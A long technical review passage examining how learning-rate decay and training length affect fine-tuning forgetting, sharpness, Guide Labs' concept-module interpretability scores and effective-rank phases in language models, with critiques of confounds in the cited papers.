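Fine-tuning disturbs a finished model's weights, as quantization does, but by training the model further rather than by rounding the weights. The training is usually brief and uses a small, specialised dataset. Developers fine-tune most language models before release, often on instructions paired with good answers, so that the model responds to a request instead of continuing the text. The model may lose some of its other abilities in the process, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

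Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) argued in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that this loss can eventually outweigh the benefits of longer pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. They called this effect catastrophic overtraining. Past a certain number of tokens, the base model (the model before fine-tuning) keeps improving, but the fine-tuned model gets worse.

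Their main example is OLMo-1B, a predecessor of the OLMo 2 models. They fine-tuned six checkpoints from its training run, spanning 0.04 to 3.1 trillion tokens, on Anthropic-HH, a collection of conversations with an assistant. For each checkpoint, they picked the learning rate that gave the best instruction following. Base-model scores rose throughout the run. After fine-tuning, however, the checkpoint at about 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the one at 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, in which another language model judges the answers, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. Overall, it performed at the level of the checkpoint at 1.5 trillion tokens.

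These checkpoints come from a single run with a falling learning rate, so the last one had both seen more data and trained at a lower rate. The same problem affects a negative result from Springer and colleagues, who saw no overtraining in a 7B OLMo 2 model up to 3 trillion tokens. That model had seen far fewer tokens per parameter than OLMo-1B, which could explain the difference, but all of its checkpoints also came from before the short, steep linear decay in which OLMo 2's quantization error jumped.

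### Small models that finished their schedules

Springer and colleagues designed a second set of experiments to remove this confound. They trained models of 15, 30 and 90 million parameters, not counting embeddings, on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text. Each run had its own cosine schedule that ended at zero, so all of these models are annealed, and the comparison is between cells B and D of the two-by-two design.

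The first experiment added random noise to the weights, scaled to the typical size of each layer's weights before training. The same amount of noise raised perplexity more in models that had trained for longer. With enough noise, perplexity first fell with longer pretraining and then rose, because the base model's gains shrank while the damage from the noise kept growing. The rise began earlier in pretraining when the noise was larger.

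Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. The distance the weights moved was roughly proportional to the fine-tuning rate and hardly depended on the length of pretraining. So the longer-trained models forgot more because a weight change of the same size did them more harm, not because their weights moved further.

In practice, developers tune the learning rate, and a model that has become fragile might do well with a lower one. Springer and colleagues therefore picked the best rate for each 30M model on each of six fine-tuning tasks. For four of the tasks, including Python code and grade-school mathematics, perplexity on general web text still got worse with long pretraining. Performance on the task itself got worse for only two. Using a rate below the best one could limit the forgetting, but the model then learned less of the new task.

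Because every run finished its schedule, a difference in final learning rate cannot explain these results. A longer decay still could explain them, as in Kumar and colleagues' quantization experiments, because the 128-billion-token run spent 32 times as many steps at low rates as the 4-billion-token run. In the controlled runs, a large part of the effect remains attributable to data, but these runs can't separate the effect of more data from that of a longer decay.

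A mathematical model in the same paper gives some reason to expect an effect of training length without any decay, because it has no learning-rate schedule at all. In it, a network of two d × d weight matrices learns to reproduce a fixed linear map. It picks up the map's features one at a time, strongest first, with strengths σ₁ > σ₂ > … > σ_d. After it has learned n features, adding noise of variance γ² to every weight gives an average loss of

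Σ_{i>n} σᵢ² + 2dγ² · Σ_{i≤n} σᵢ + a constant

The first sum is the loss from features the network has yet to learn, and the second is the damage that noise does to those it has learned. Learning feature n removes σₙ² from the first sum and adds 2dγ²σₙ to the second, so it lowers the noisy loss only if σₙ is greater than 2dγ². With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, that threshold is 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 2 lowers the noisy loss by 3, while learning one of strength 0.3 raises it by 0.06. Late in training, only weak features remain to be learned, and learning each one raises the noisy loss. This analysis covers a linear network, not a language model, so it shows only that longer training can be enough to cause overtraining.

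### Sharpness and forgetting along SmolLM3's run

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute more of the forgetting to the schedule. They argue that learning-rate decay makes the base model sharper and that sharper models forget more when fine-tuned.

Measuring curvature directly is too expensive in models with billions of weights, so they used a proxy. They added random noise ε, with a standard deviation of σ = 10⁻⁵, to every weight and measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed:

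estimated sharpness = average of KL(predictions with noise ‖ predictions without noise)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they move apart. The average covers about 4,000 texts and ten draws of noise. For noise this small, the average KL is roughly (σ²/2) · tr(F), where F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the predictions respond to changes in the weights. The proxy therefore adds up sensitivity over all directions, like the trace of the Hessian, rather than measuring only the steepest one. It still closely followed the largest curvature throughout training in a 14-million-parameter Pythia model, which is small enough to calculate that curvature exactly. One weakness is that the noise has the same size everywhere, so the result also depends on the size of the weights, which may change as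 weight decay weakens.

Rofin and colleagues applied the proxy to checkpoints of five public models. Two of them, SmolLM3 and the 8-billion-parameter Apertus, were trained with warmup-stable-decay schedules. In both, estimated sharpness stayed flat during the constant phase and rose steeply once the learning rate began to fall.

They then fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in the runs on Anthropic-HH for 500 steps, at fixed learning rates, and measured the drop in average accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks. At high fine-tuning learning rates, later checkpoints lost more accuracy. In SmolLM3, the accuracy drop jumped when the pretraining learning rate began to fall and sharpness began to rise.

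A calculation in one direction shows why sharpness and the fine-tuning rate could have similar effects. Suppose the fine-tuning loss has slope g and curvature h. A step at learning rate η moves the weight by ηg and lowers the loss by ηg²(1 − ηh/2), so

distance moved per unit of improvement = 1 / (g(1 − ηh/2))

This is 5% above its minimum at ηh = 0.1, twice the minimum at ηh = 1, and four times the minimum at ηh = 1.5. Only the product ηh matters here, so doubling the curvature wastes as much movement as doubling the learning rate.

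Rofin and colleagues found something similar in real models. When they fine-tuned four 1B models at several learning rates, higher rates caused more forgetting even when the models reached the same fine-tuning loss. Starting from a later OLMo checkpoint had a similar effect to raising the rate. They present the checkpoint comparison as a test of sharpness, but the later checkpoints had also seen more data, so the comparison has the same confound that the paper sets out to resolve.

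### What the angle between representations shows

The paper also measured how far fine-tuning moves a model's internal representations. For one layer, Rofin and colleagues found the k directions along which the base model's activations vary most, and the same number for the fine-tuned model. If the rows of Q_base and Q_FT hold those directions, the mean principal angle is

(1/k) · Σ arccos(sᵢ)

where s₁ to s_k are the singular values of Q_base · Q_FTᵀ. The angle is zero if both models use the same k-dimensional space and 90° if the two spaces are perpendicular.

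In four layers of SmolLM3, the angle between a checkpoint's representations and those of its fine-tuned copy stayed about the same for checkpoints from the constant learning-rate phase and rose sharply for those from the decay phase. The same fine-tuning recipe therefore moved the representations further in checkpoints from the decay phase.

The larger angle between the base and fine-tuned checkpoints after the decay does not show that annealing itself reorganised SmolLM3's representations, let alone made them clearer. Even if the activations used exactly the same directions before and after the decay, the angle would grow if each fine-tuning step turned those directions further. Testing for reorganisation would require measuring the angle between the base checkpoints at the start and end of the decay, with no fine-tuning, and comparing it with a control run that continued for just as long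 at the constant rate.

The angle can also misstate the amount of change. It stays at zero if features rotate within the top k directions, and it can jump if two directions near the cut-off have almost equal variance and swap places. Rofin and colleagues checked the angle in Gemma 3 1B against sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features that are often easier to interpret. During fine-tuning, the angle and the change in those features were almost perfectly correlated. This supports using the angle to measure how much fine-tuning changes a model, which is a separate question from how annealing changes one.

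### A causal test that failed

Developers decide when the learning rate falls, so a jump at exactly that point suggests that decay caused it. But developers often change the training text at the same time, as OLMo 2's developers did. Rofin and colleagues do not report whether the data mix of SmolLM3 or Apertus changed during decay, so new data could also have caused both jumps. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues provide better evidence, though only about curvature. Their 160M model trained on a single dataset and became sharper in every cooldown.

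Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence on decay and sharpness is correlational, so they "technically cannot claim causality". In one direct test, they trained two copies of a SmolLM3 checkpoint from step 3.8 million for another 2,000 steps of about 2 million tokens each. They kept the original constant learning rate for one copy and lowered the rate linearly to zero over the last 1,000 steps for the other.

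Sharpness followed nearly the same path in both copies and, if anything, drifted slightly down. The paper suggests that switching to a different dataset may have disturbed the result, or that 2,000 steps were too few. The second explanation seems more likely, since both copies trained on the new dataset. A decay of 1,000 steps is also tiny compared with the millions of steps before it. Still, this is the paper's only experiment that varies only the decay, and sharpness did not rise as predicted.

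### Changing the sharpness on purpose

Watts and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they intervened during pretraining. They measure forgetting as the loss on general web text after fine-tuning, and they compare models at the same loss on the new task so that a model does not look robust merely because it has learned little. They fine-tuned every base model at many learning rates to find the best available trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting.

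If Δ is the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights, and the base model is near a minimum, then

forgetting ≈ ½ · ‖Δ‖² · κ

where κ is the curvature of the pretraining loss along Δ. Unlike rounding, fine-tuning moves the weights in one particular direction, and only the curvature there matters.

Four experiments used 60-million-parameter models, 192 billion pretraining tokens and fine-tuning on StarCoder, a collection of program code:

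| Change in pretraining | Kept the same | Web-text loss after equal learning of code |
|---|---|---|
| SAM instead of AdamW throughout | Data, cosine schedule | Rises by 0.1 instead of 0.5 |
| SAM instead of AdamW during decay only | Data, warmup-stable-decay schedule | Lower |
| Decay over 5% of the run instead of 20% | Data, optimizer, final learning rate | Lower |
| Higher peak learning rate | Data, optimizer, cosine schedule | Lower |

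The comparison of decay lengths is the most useful one here because all the models saw the same data and ended at the same learning rate. Those with a shorter decay performed better after fine-tuning. The 20% decay gave the best base model, but the 5% decay, the shortest tried, gave the best fine-tuned model. So the schedule affects forgetting even when the amount of data is fixed. The long decays in Springer and colleagues' controlled runs could therefore have contributed to their results.

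The SAM optimizer, which favours weights with low loss all around them, reduced forgetting without any change to the learning-rate schedule. The SAM models had lower curvature along the fine-tuning direction, and Watts and colleagues attribute the reduced forgetting to this rather than to smaller fine-tuning steps. A falling learning rate therefore need not cause as much forgetting as it does with AdamW.

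These results don't rule out an effect of data. Under complete cosine schedules, AdamW models became more sensitive as pretraining grew from 12 to 192 billion tokens. On three of five fine-tuning datasets, their best achievable fine-tuning result began to worsen once the base model's loss had fallen to about 3.43. SAM models kept improving over the same range. More data therefore seems to do harm mainly when the optimizer can move into sharper regions of the loss landscape.

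The approach also reduced forgetting in the 1B OLMo 2 model that Watts and colleagues annealed with each optimizer. The SAM version scored slightly lower before fine-tuning, at 42.9 against 43.2, but it lost 31% less after fine-tuning on one mathematics dataset, 22% less on another and 35% less on instructions. The paper reports an improvement for a fourth dataset, of texts about music, in one passage but no improvement in its conclusion.

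Lower curvature went with less forgetting in these experiments, but nobody can yet use it to calculate how much less. Watts and colleagues found that the quadratic formula usually overestimated the loss after fine-tuning, especially for models with more pretraining. Springer and colleagues found the opposite in their 30M models, where large weight changes raised the loss far more than the formula predicted. The two groups used different models and fine-tuning data, and neither result explains the other.

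### Leaving out the decay

If decay makes models harder to fine-tune, a developer might get a better fine-tuned model by leaving it out. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) tested this with a 1B model trained on 350 billion tokens and an 8B model trained on 500 billion. At each size, they compared a constant rate after warmup with cosine, linear and warmup-stable-decay schedules that fell to 10% of the peak or to zero. They then fine-tuned every model on the same instruction dataset, choosing the learning rate separately for each.

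Before fine-tuning, the constant-rate models had a higher loss than the best decayed models, 2.431 against 2.360 at 1B and 2.119 against 1.992 at 8B. After fine-tuning, they had the highest average score on AlpacaEval, MMLU and TruthfulQA (a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions), 54.4 against 54.1 at 1B and 55.0 against 53.9 at 8B. The trace of the Hessian, a measure of sharpness, was two to three times higher in the decayed 1B models. Among the seven schedules tried at that size, sharper models tended to score lower after fine-tuning (a correlation of −0.71).

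A gap of 0.3 points between single pretraining runs could be noise. These averages also measure a model's performance after fine-tuning, not how much it has forgotten. The constant-rate models' lead came from AlpacaEval and TruthfulQA. On MMLU, which depends most on knowledge from pretraining, the best decayed model was about a point ahead at both sizes.

A second experiment comes closer to measuring forgetting. Yano and colleagues pretrained 8B models at a constant learning rate, then trained them on another 225 billion tokens of curated text, either at the same constant rate or with the rate falling to zero. Both versions happened to need the same fine-tuning rate, so they differ only in the decay.

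| Test | Constant rate, before → after fine-tuning | Decayed, before → after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| DROP, reading comprehension | 49.7 → 36.4 | 50.6 → 32.6 |
| GSM8K, grade-school mathematics | 52.8 → 54.7 | 53.9 → 34.5 |

(For GSM8K, the prompts contained eight worked examples before fine-tuning and one after, so only the comparison between models is safe.)

The decayed model started slightly ahead on both tests and finished well behind. After fine-tuning, its average over seven tests was 2.5 points lower than the other model's, entirely because of its mathematics score. It averaged half a point higher on the other six. Both 1B versions lost only slightly more than a point on DROP. Annealing can make a model forget more, but in these results the harm affected particular skills and depended on the model's size.

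### How much is left for data

Yano and colleagues also trained 1B models on 2 trillion tokens, which roughly fills all four cells. Here the annealed models are those with a warmup-stable-decay schedule ending at zero:

| Cell | Tokens | Learning rate | Base benchmarks, before | MMLU, after | TruthfulQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 350 billion | Constant | 58.0 | 35.9 | 43.4 |
| B | 350 billion | Annealed | 58.5 | 36.7 | 40.2 |
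| C | 2 trillion | Constant | 60.7 | 34.5 | 38.7 |
| D | 2 trillion | Annealed | 62.2 | 33.7 | 38.4 |

The pattern that Springer and colleagues described appears even without decay. From A to C, the constant-rate models, the base model improves by 2.7 points, but its MMLU score after fine-tuning drops by 1.4. Between the annealed models, B and D, that score drops by 3.0. Annealing raises the early model's fine-tuned score by 0.8 points and lowers the late model's by the same amount, which suggests that decay does harm only after long training. TruthfulQA scores also fall with more data, by 4.7 points between the constant-rate models and by 1.8 between the annealed ones, but this may be because the extra text taught the models more misconceptions, rather than because of forgetting.

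In this grid, data accounts for the larger share of the effect, but the evidence is weak. The longer runs used batches four times as large, which reduces gradient noise and so acts somewhat like a lower learning rate. The "unannealed" model C may therefore have been partly annealed. All four models also score not far above 25% on MMLU, the accuracy expected from guessing among four options.

In SmolLM3, by contrast, sharpness stayed flat and representations became no easier to move over trillions of tokens at a constant learning rate. Forgetting jumped only during the decay. At least with Rofin and colleagues' fixed fine-tuning recipe, most of the late increase in forgetting in this model coincides with the decay, or with any other changes that happened at the same time.

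The experiments give the strongest evidence for an effect of decay with the data held fixed. An effect of data is also likely, because models with complete schedules still become more fragile with longer training, but how much of that comes from their longer decays is unknown. The evidence for a combined effect is the small MMLU differences and SAM's growing advantage in longer runs. Cooling one run at several points in training and then fine-tuning the resulting models would measure all three effects, but none of the four papers does this. Such an experiment could start from Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues' five cooled 160M models.

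OLMo-1B performs worse after fine-tuning from the 3-trillion-token checkpoint than from the 2.3-trillion-token one, but there is no basis for estimating how much of the drop comes from the learning-rate schedule and how much from the additional training. The drop is also not a good reason to plan a shorter run. The learning rate was still higher at the earlier checkpoint, whereas a run planned to end at 2.3 trillion tokens would normally have annealed it by then.

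## Interpretability scores of one model family before and after annealing

Quantization and fine-tuning show how a model reacts when its weights are disturbed, but not whether annealing makes an undisturbed model's internal representations clearer. The most direct test so far is in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, in which Guide Labs scored the same models for interpretability before and after annealing. The paper reports that three of the four scores barely changed and the fourth improved 3- to 10-fold. But Guide Labs also changed other training settings during annealing, so the improvement may have little to do with the learning rate.

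### Predictions as sums of concepts

In an ordinary language model, the last hidden state goes straight to the unembedding matrix, which scores the possible tokens. The Guide Labs models have a concept module in between. It splits the hidden state h into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

The known part, k̂, is a weighted sum of vectors, one for each of 33,732 concepts with human-readable names. Each weight lies between 0 and 1 and is the module's estimate of whether that concept is present. The unknown part, û, is a similar sum over 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model learns during training. The remainder, ε, is whatever the two sums do not capture.

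The unembedding matrix is linear, so a token's score is exactly the sum of the three parts' contributions. A user can see which named concepts raised the score and by how much.

The team automatically labelled each passage of the training text to teach the module its concepts. Because the module's early estimates are poor, they also used teacher forcing, which replaces the estimated known part with one built from the correct labels for part of the time during training.

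The team scored each model on four measures:

| Measure | What it captures | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Error in detecting which labelled concepts a passage contains | Lower |
| Concept independence loss | How much the known and unknown parts vary together | Lower |
| Concept contribution | Share of a token's score that comes from k̂ and û, not from ε | Higher |
| Known concept alignment | How well the tokens that a concept's vector favours match its name, rated 1 to 5 by another language model | Higher |

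If the known part adds 3 to a token's score and the unknown part and the remainder add 1 each, concept contribution is 4/5, or 0.8. The measure uses absolute values, so negative contributions count too. Training directly or indirectly favors good scores on the first three measures, but no part of the training objective directly rewards alignment.

All four scores measure the concept module that Guide Labs built into its models. They don't show whether an ordinary language model, which has no such module, has clearer features after annealing.

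### The scores

The comparison covers only the models' diffusion version, which fills in masked tokens. The team trained four to six model sizes at each of four compute budgets, from 10¹⁹ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ operations. They used a warmup-stable-decay schedule, in which the learning rate falls linearly to zero over the last 20% of training, and ran a separate decay from each unannealed checkpoint.

The team also fitted a trend line to each measure against compute. In the table below, the slope is the change in score for each tenfold increase in compute, and R² is the share of the variation between checkpoints that the trend accounts for.

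| Measure | Change in score with annealing | Slope, before → after | R², before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | At most 0.02 | Rounds to zero in both | 0.014 → 0.648 |
| Concept independence loss | From 30–80 to 5–20 | −17.4 → −7.5 | 0.141 → 0.801 |
| Concept contribution | At most 0.02 | 0.057 → 0.073 | 0.350 → 0.536 |
| Known concept alignment | Essentially none | 0.447 → 0.449 | 0.609 → 0.645 |

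These slopes and R² values come from the appendix's table, which differs slightly from its prose. The prose gives an annealed R² of 0.79 for independence, an annealed slope of 0.437 for alignment, and two R² values for alignment that are within 0.01 of each other. In the table, the two alignment R² values differ by 0.036.

A more serious problem is the claim that concept loss is robust to annealing. The scores lie roughly between 0.0016 and 0.0028, so a limit of 0.02 on the change is about ten times the scores and would allow almost any change.

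Concept loss is small because it averages over all 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given passage. If a passage had 10 labels, a module that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, 10 in 33,732, would already score 0.0027. Useful differences therefore appear in the third or fourth decimal place. Before annealing, the scores had almost no relationship with compute (R² = 0.014). The rise in R² to 0.648 after annealing suggests that annealing changed the scores enough to matter on this scale.

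For independence, the trend is clearer after annealing mostly because the scores scatter less around it. If both R² values come from straight-line fits to the same checkpoints, the typical distance of a checkpoint from the line shrank about 11-fold, while the slope became only 2.3 times shallower. Before annealing, models trained with similar compute had very different scores, and annealing brought those scores much closer together.

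Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), a post for a wider audience, reports that larger interpretable models detect concepts more reliably and separate the known and unknown parts more cleanly. This is the company's main claim about scale, and the evidence for it comes from annealed checkpoints. Measuring the same runs before the learning-rate decay would have shown little sign that either property improved with compute.

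### Two values for one exponent

The same appendix examines how annealing affects the growth of the best model size with compute. According to its text, the exponent rose from 0.574 before annealing to 0.686 after, while the lowest loss at each compute budget changed by at most 0.11 nats (the unit for loss computed with natural logarithms).

As in the earlier scaling-law disputes, the best model size at a given budget would not change if annealing lowered every model's loss by the same amount. The exponent changes only if annealing helps some model sizes more than others and shifts the best size by different proportions at different budgets.

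The largest budget here is 31 times the smallest. Over that range, the best model size grows 7.2-fold with an exponent of 0.574 and 10.5-fold with an exponent of 0.686. A developer who relied on unannealed checkpoints and extrapolated to much larger budgets would choose too small a model.

However, the appendix's table gives the annealed exponent as 0.503, not 0.686. With that value, the best model grows only 5.6-fold, and annealing lowers the exponent from its unannealed value of 0.574 instead of raising it. An earlier release of *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* contains the same conflict, and its main results also list 0.503, with a 90% interval from 0.442 to 0.598. That interval includes 0.574, so annealing may not have changed the exponent.

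Two tables give 0.503, so that figure is more likely to be correct than the one in the prose, which may come from an older fit. The rise to 0.686 mentioned earlier is therefore not reliable evidence that annealing favours larger models.

### What else changed during annealing

While the learning rate fell, the team reduced the probability of teacher forcing for the known part from 0.5 to zero. They also made the module sparse, so only its 32 strongest known and 128 strongest unknown concepts could contribute to a prediction. Annealing thus moved the models from their training configuration to the one users would run.

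The Guide Labs team explains the results mainly by these other changes. Alignment depends only on the concept vectors and the unembedding matrix, so how the module mixes its parts doesn't affect the calculation. Concept loss and contribution depend on that mixing and should shift modestly. Independence compares k̂ and û, which sparsity and the end of teacher forcing both act on directly, so it should be the most sensitive. The observed pattern fits this account, in which the learning rate has no special role.

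The formula for independence makes a strong effect of sparsity plausible. For M tokens and hidden states of length d, the measure is

‖ΨᵀΦ‖² / (d²(M − 1))

The rows of Φ and Ψ hold the known and unknown parts at each token, after subtracting their averages. The numerator is the sum of the squared entries of ΨᵀΦ, each of which measures how one coordinate of û varies with one coordinate of k̂. The formula does not correct for the size of the known and unknown parts. Halving all the unknown parts would cut the score fourfold, even if they remained equally correlated with the known parts. A 3- to 10-fold drop requires shrinking them to between 58% and 32% of their original length. Keeping only 128 terms from a sum of 101,196 could easily shrink them that much.

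Shrinking every vector by the same factor would reduce the slope and the scatter together and leave R² at 0.14, so it would not explain the clearer trend. The models must also have become more alike. Sparsity could have caused this if the many weak concepts contributed erratically from one checkpoint to the next. A lower learning rate could also have caused it by reducing the random movement of the weights.

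The effect of teacher forcing is harder to reconcile with the team's explanation. Guide Labs trained the 8-billion-parameter Steerling-8B on 1.2 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate. Independence loss stayed near zero for two thirds of the run, then rose to about 2.7. The team attributes the rise partly to the decline in teacher forcing, which left the two parts encoding overlapping information. In the annealing comparison, however, a further reduction in teacher forcing coincided with less overlap. Either another change outweighed the effect of this reduction, or that effect depends on the rest of the setup.

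Contribution changed a lot at a constant learning rate too, rising from 0.62 to 0.85 over the same run, so large changes in these scores don't require annealing.

The team later lowered Steerling-8B's learning rate to zero over another 150 billion tokens. Independence loss fell by 19%, from 1.907 to 1.546, contribution rose from 0.851 to 0.876, and alignment rose from 3.73 to 3.77. This second comparison is even less controlled, because the team also changed the data mix, the masking, the sparsity and the independence penalty. They credit the new penalty for the drop in independence loss.

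The paper leaves some doubt even about which settings changed in the smaller models. The settings table already limits the known part to 16 concepts before annealing, so raising the limit to 32 would have made it less sparse. For the unknown part, the teacher-forcing probability is 1.0 during annealing. By the paper's definition, this means training always replaces the module's estimate with the exact target, but the appendix describes the same setting as full reliance on the module's estimate.

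### What the unchanged score can tell us

Alignment is the best of the four measures for studying the learning rate, because its calculation doesn't involve sparsity or teacher forcing. It can change only if the weights change. Its stability is some evidence against the idea that annealing makes a model's concepts clearer, at least in the sense of tying each concept more closely to the right words.

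But teacher forcing affects how the model trains, and therefore its weights. In a separate experiment at a constant learning rate, the team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with two teacher-forcing schedules. Alignment rose to about 3.7 when the teacher-forcing probability stayed at 0.5 and stalled near 2.6 when it fell to zero. The probability also fell to zero during annealing, though much later in training. The lower learning rate could have improved alignment while the removal of teacher forcing reduced it, leaving almost no net change.

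The rating is also coarse because it uses only the highest-scoring tokens for each concept vector. A vector could move closer to its ideal direction without changing which tokens those are.

### A test of the learning rate alone

Training two extra branches from each unannealed checkpoint would separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the teacher-forcing and sparsity settings. One branch would lower the learning rate and leave those settings unchanged. The other would change the settings as before but keep the learning rate constant. Both should train on the same text for as long as the original decay.

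The 3- to 10-fold drop in independence loss could be attributed to the learning rate only if the first branch reproduced most of it and the second showed little of it. If only the second branch reproduced the drop, the new settings would be responsible. If neither did, the effect would depend on the combination of the two. The same comparison would show whether opposing effects had cancelled out in alignment.

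The branch with the lower learning rate would also need a control that continued training with everything unchanged. With an 80/20 schedule, an annealed model has trained on a quarter more text than the checkpoint it started from. The extra text is unlikely to explain the fall in independence loss, since the trend before annealing predicts a drop of less than 2 points for 25% more compute, but it could contribute to the smaller changes.

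The team should run all the models with the same settings during scoring and report a version of independence that corrects for vector length, such as a correlation. The first check would be to apply the sparsity limits to an unannealed checkpoint and score it again, which requires no training. If independence loss dropped several-fold, the original result would provide little evidence about the effect of annealing.

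Independent replication would be valuable because Guide Labs is studying its own architecture with measures it chose. The paper's last author, Julius Adebayo, is the company's co-founder and chief executive. *Interpretable Intelligence* (Adebayo, 2024) argues that explaining models after training has failed and that companies should instead build them to be understandable. Guide Labs therefore has a commercial interest in good scores, although it also published the appendix that lets readers question them.

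### Other matched comparisons

Apart from the inconclusive probe experiment by Dremov and colleagues, no study seems to have applied probes, sparse autoencoders or circuit analysis to matched annealed and unannealed language models. The search was short and could have missed one, particularly in circuit analysis, where papers often describe their checkpoints only briefly.

Several studies track features through training without such a match. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) trains a new sparse autoencoder for every layer of every checkpoint, then pairs up similar features in consecutive checkpoints. One of its measures is the share of features at step 1,000 that survive to step 143,000, the last step of a Pythia run. Pythia's learning rate is at 70% of its peak and still rising at step 1,000, and is down to 10% of its peak at step 143,000. A feature could disappear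 because of further data or because of the decay.

*Learning to Read Out* (2026) studies the unembedding matrix of Pythia-160M at 32 checkpoints. A sparse autoencoder trained on the final matrix reconstructs that matrix well but fails on early ones. This is good evidence that the readout changes during training, but the learning-rate schedule confounds any explanation of why it changes.

One experiment outside language modelling does isolate the effect of the schedule. *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter* (2026) describes a small network that analyses data from quantum simulators through several parallel branches. Training switches off unneeded branches, and researchers interpret the network from those that remain. Activity in the unused branches settles at a level roughly proportional to the learning rate, never at exactly zero.

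With the learning rate fixed at 0.01, the unused branches stayed active at about that level and overlapped with the weakest useful ones, so it was hard to tell which branches the network needed. Four annealing schedules with the same training budget all reduced this background activity and clearly separated the two groups, which made the network easier to interpret.

Something similar might happen in the Guide Labs models. If absent concepts stay slightly active while the learning rate is high, lowering the rate would make the concepts that are present stand out more. That could explain why concept loss follows compute only after annealing. The branch that changes only the learning rate would also test this.

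## Effective rank and the geometry of representations

Effective rank measures how many directions a set of activations or a weight matrix uses. Unlike the Guide Labs scores, it can be computed for any saved checkpoint of an ordinary language model, without labels, probes or further training. The loss falls almost steadily during a run, but effective rank rises and falls, and some researchers interpret these changes as stages in a model's development. However, the learning rate, batch size and weight decay can also change effective rank.

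### Counting directions

A matrix stretches space by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values σ₁, σ₂, … are those amounts. Dividing each one by their total gives shares p₁, p₂, … that add up to 1. Then

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_k · ln p_k)

A matrix with two singular values has an effective rank of 2 if they are equal and 1 if one of them is zero. If they are 3 and 1, their shares of their sum are 0.75 and 0.25, and the effective rank is about 1.75.

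Papers apply the formula differently, so values from the following two can't be compared directly. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) uses the variance of the activations in each direction, which is proportional to the square of the singular value. The shares in the example then become 0.9 and 0.1, and the effective rank drops to 1.38. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues, 2026) mostly studies the unembedding matrix, or readout, and leaves the singular values unsquared. It also divides the result by its maximum, so 50% means 32 directions in a model with 64-dimensional hidden states and 384 in one with 768-dimensional hidden states.

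Neither a high nor a low effective rank is good in itself. A random matrix has a high effective rank, and a low one may mean that a model has either organised its information or lost some of it.

### Three phases in OLMo 2 and Pythia

Li and colleagues ran 15,000 web texts through checkpoints of OLMo 2 and Pythia models and measured the last layer's activations at the final token of each text. The effective rank of these activations first collapsed, while the models produced repetitive text with little relation to the context. It then grew two- to threefold, and later shrank as the variance concentrated in the strongest directions. The same sequence appeared in models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The paper calls these the warmup, entropy-seeking and compression-seeking phases. Calling them collapse, expansion and compression is plainer and avoids confusing the first phase with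 learning-rate warmup.

| Phase | Effective rank | Learning rate in Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse | Falls quickly | Rises towards its peak |
| Expansion | Grows two- to threefold | Starts near its peak |
| Compression | Falls | Ends at 10% of its peak |

Li and colleagues did not control for the schedule. They note that the collapse coincides with the rise in the learning rate, but they don't discuss the later decay, and they describe their findings as mainly correlational. Finding the phases at every Pythia size doesn't rule out the schedule as a cause, because all the sizes share one schedule. OLMo 2 follows a different schedule, but its learning rate also warms up and then decays.

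Whether learning-rate decay could have triggered compression depends on when compression began. Pythia's learning rate stays within 2% of its peak until step 14,300, so decay could hardly have triggered a compression that began before then. If compression began halfway through the run, when the learning rate was at 56% of its peak, decay would be a serious candidate for the cause. The paper plots the phases but gives no step numbers for their boundaries.

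Effective rank can't simply be following the learning rate. After warmup the rate only falls, while effective rank first rises and then falls. The 7B OLMo 2 model even went through further expansion and compression late in pretraining. In later training of an 8B Llama model, fine-tuning on instructions and on human preferences raised effective rank and reinforcement learning lowered it, although the paper lists a warmup and linear decay for all these stages. Learning-rate decay could still affect when compression starts or how far it goes.

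### Phases without a schedule

Li and colleagues also reproduced all three phases in a small linear network whose equations have a fixed learning rate. The network sorts examples into classes, which stand in for tokens. Compression occurred only when some classes were more common than others and the network had fewer internal dimensions than classes. When the researchers removed either condition, effective rank kept growing. Language models meet both conditions.

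Common classes separate first. When the rare ones follow, there are no free dimensions left, so the network stores much of the new information in directions that are already strong. Apart from its sign, the growth of each singular value is

dσᵢ/dt = η · gᵢ · σᵢ

where gᵢ depends on how the current errors line up with direction i. If gᵢ were the same everywhere, all the singular values would grow by the same percentage and effective rank would stay constant. It falls only when the strong directions also grow at a faster percentage rate.

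The learning rate η multiplies every growth rate equally, so in this network a schedule would change how fast training passes through the phases, but not their order. The initial collapse also doesn't require learning-rate warmup. Both points argue against attributing the whole pattern to the schedule, but the equations leave out batch noise and weight decay, two of the main mechanisms through which a learning rate could alter the geometry of a real model.

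### Abilities along the way

The paper links the expansion and compression phases to model abilities. In Pythia, agreement with short word sequences from the training text peaked late in the expansion. Accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, rose through both phases. Accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model must produce the answer itself, rose mostly during compression.

Li and colleagues suggest that the model first learns short-range statistics and later learns to use longer contexts. Annealing might produce a similar split, as it seemed to in Qi and colleagues' multiple-choice and mathematics scores. The parallel is loose because TriviaQA answers are far shorter than worked solutions, but the Pythia data don't rule it out.

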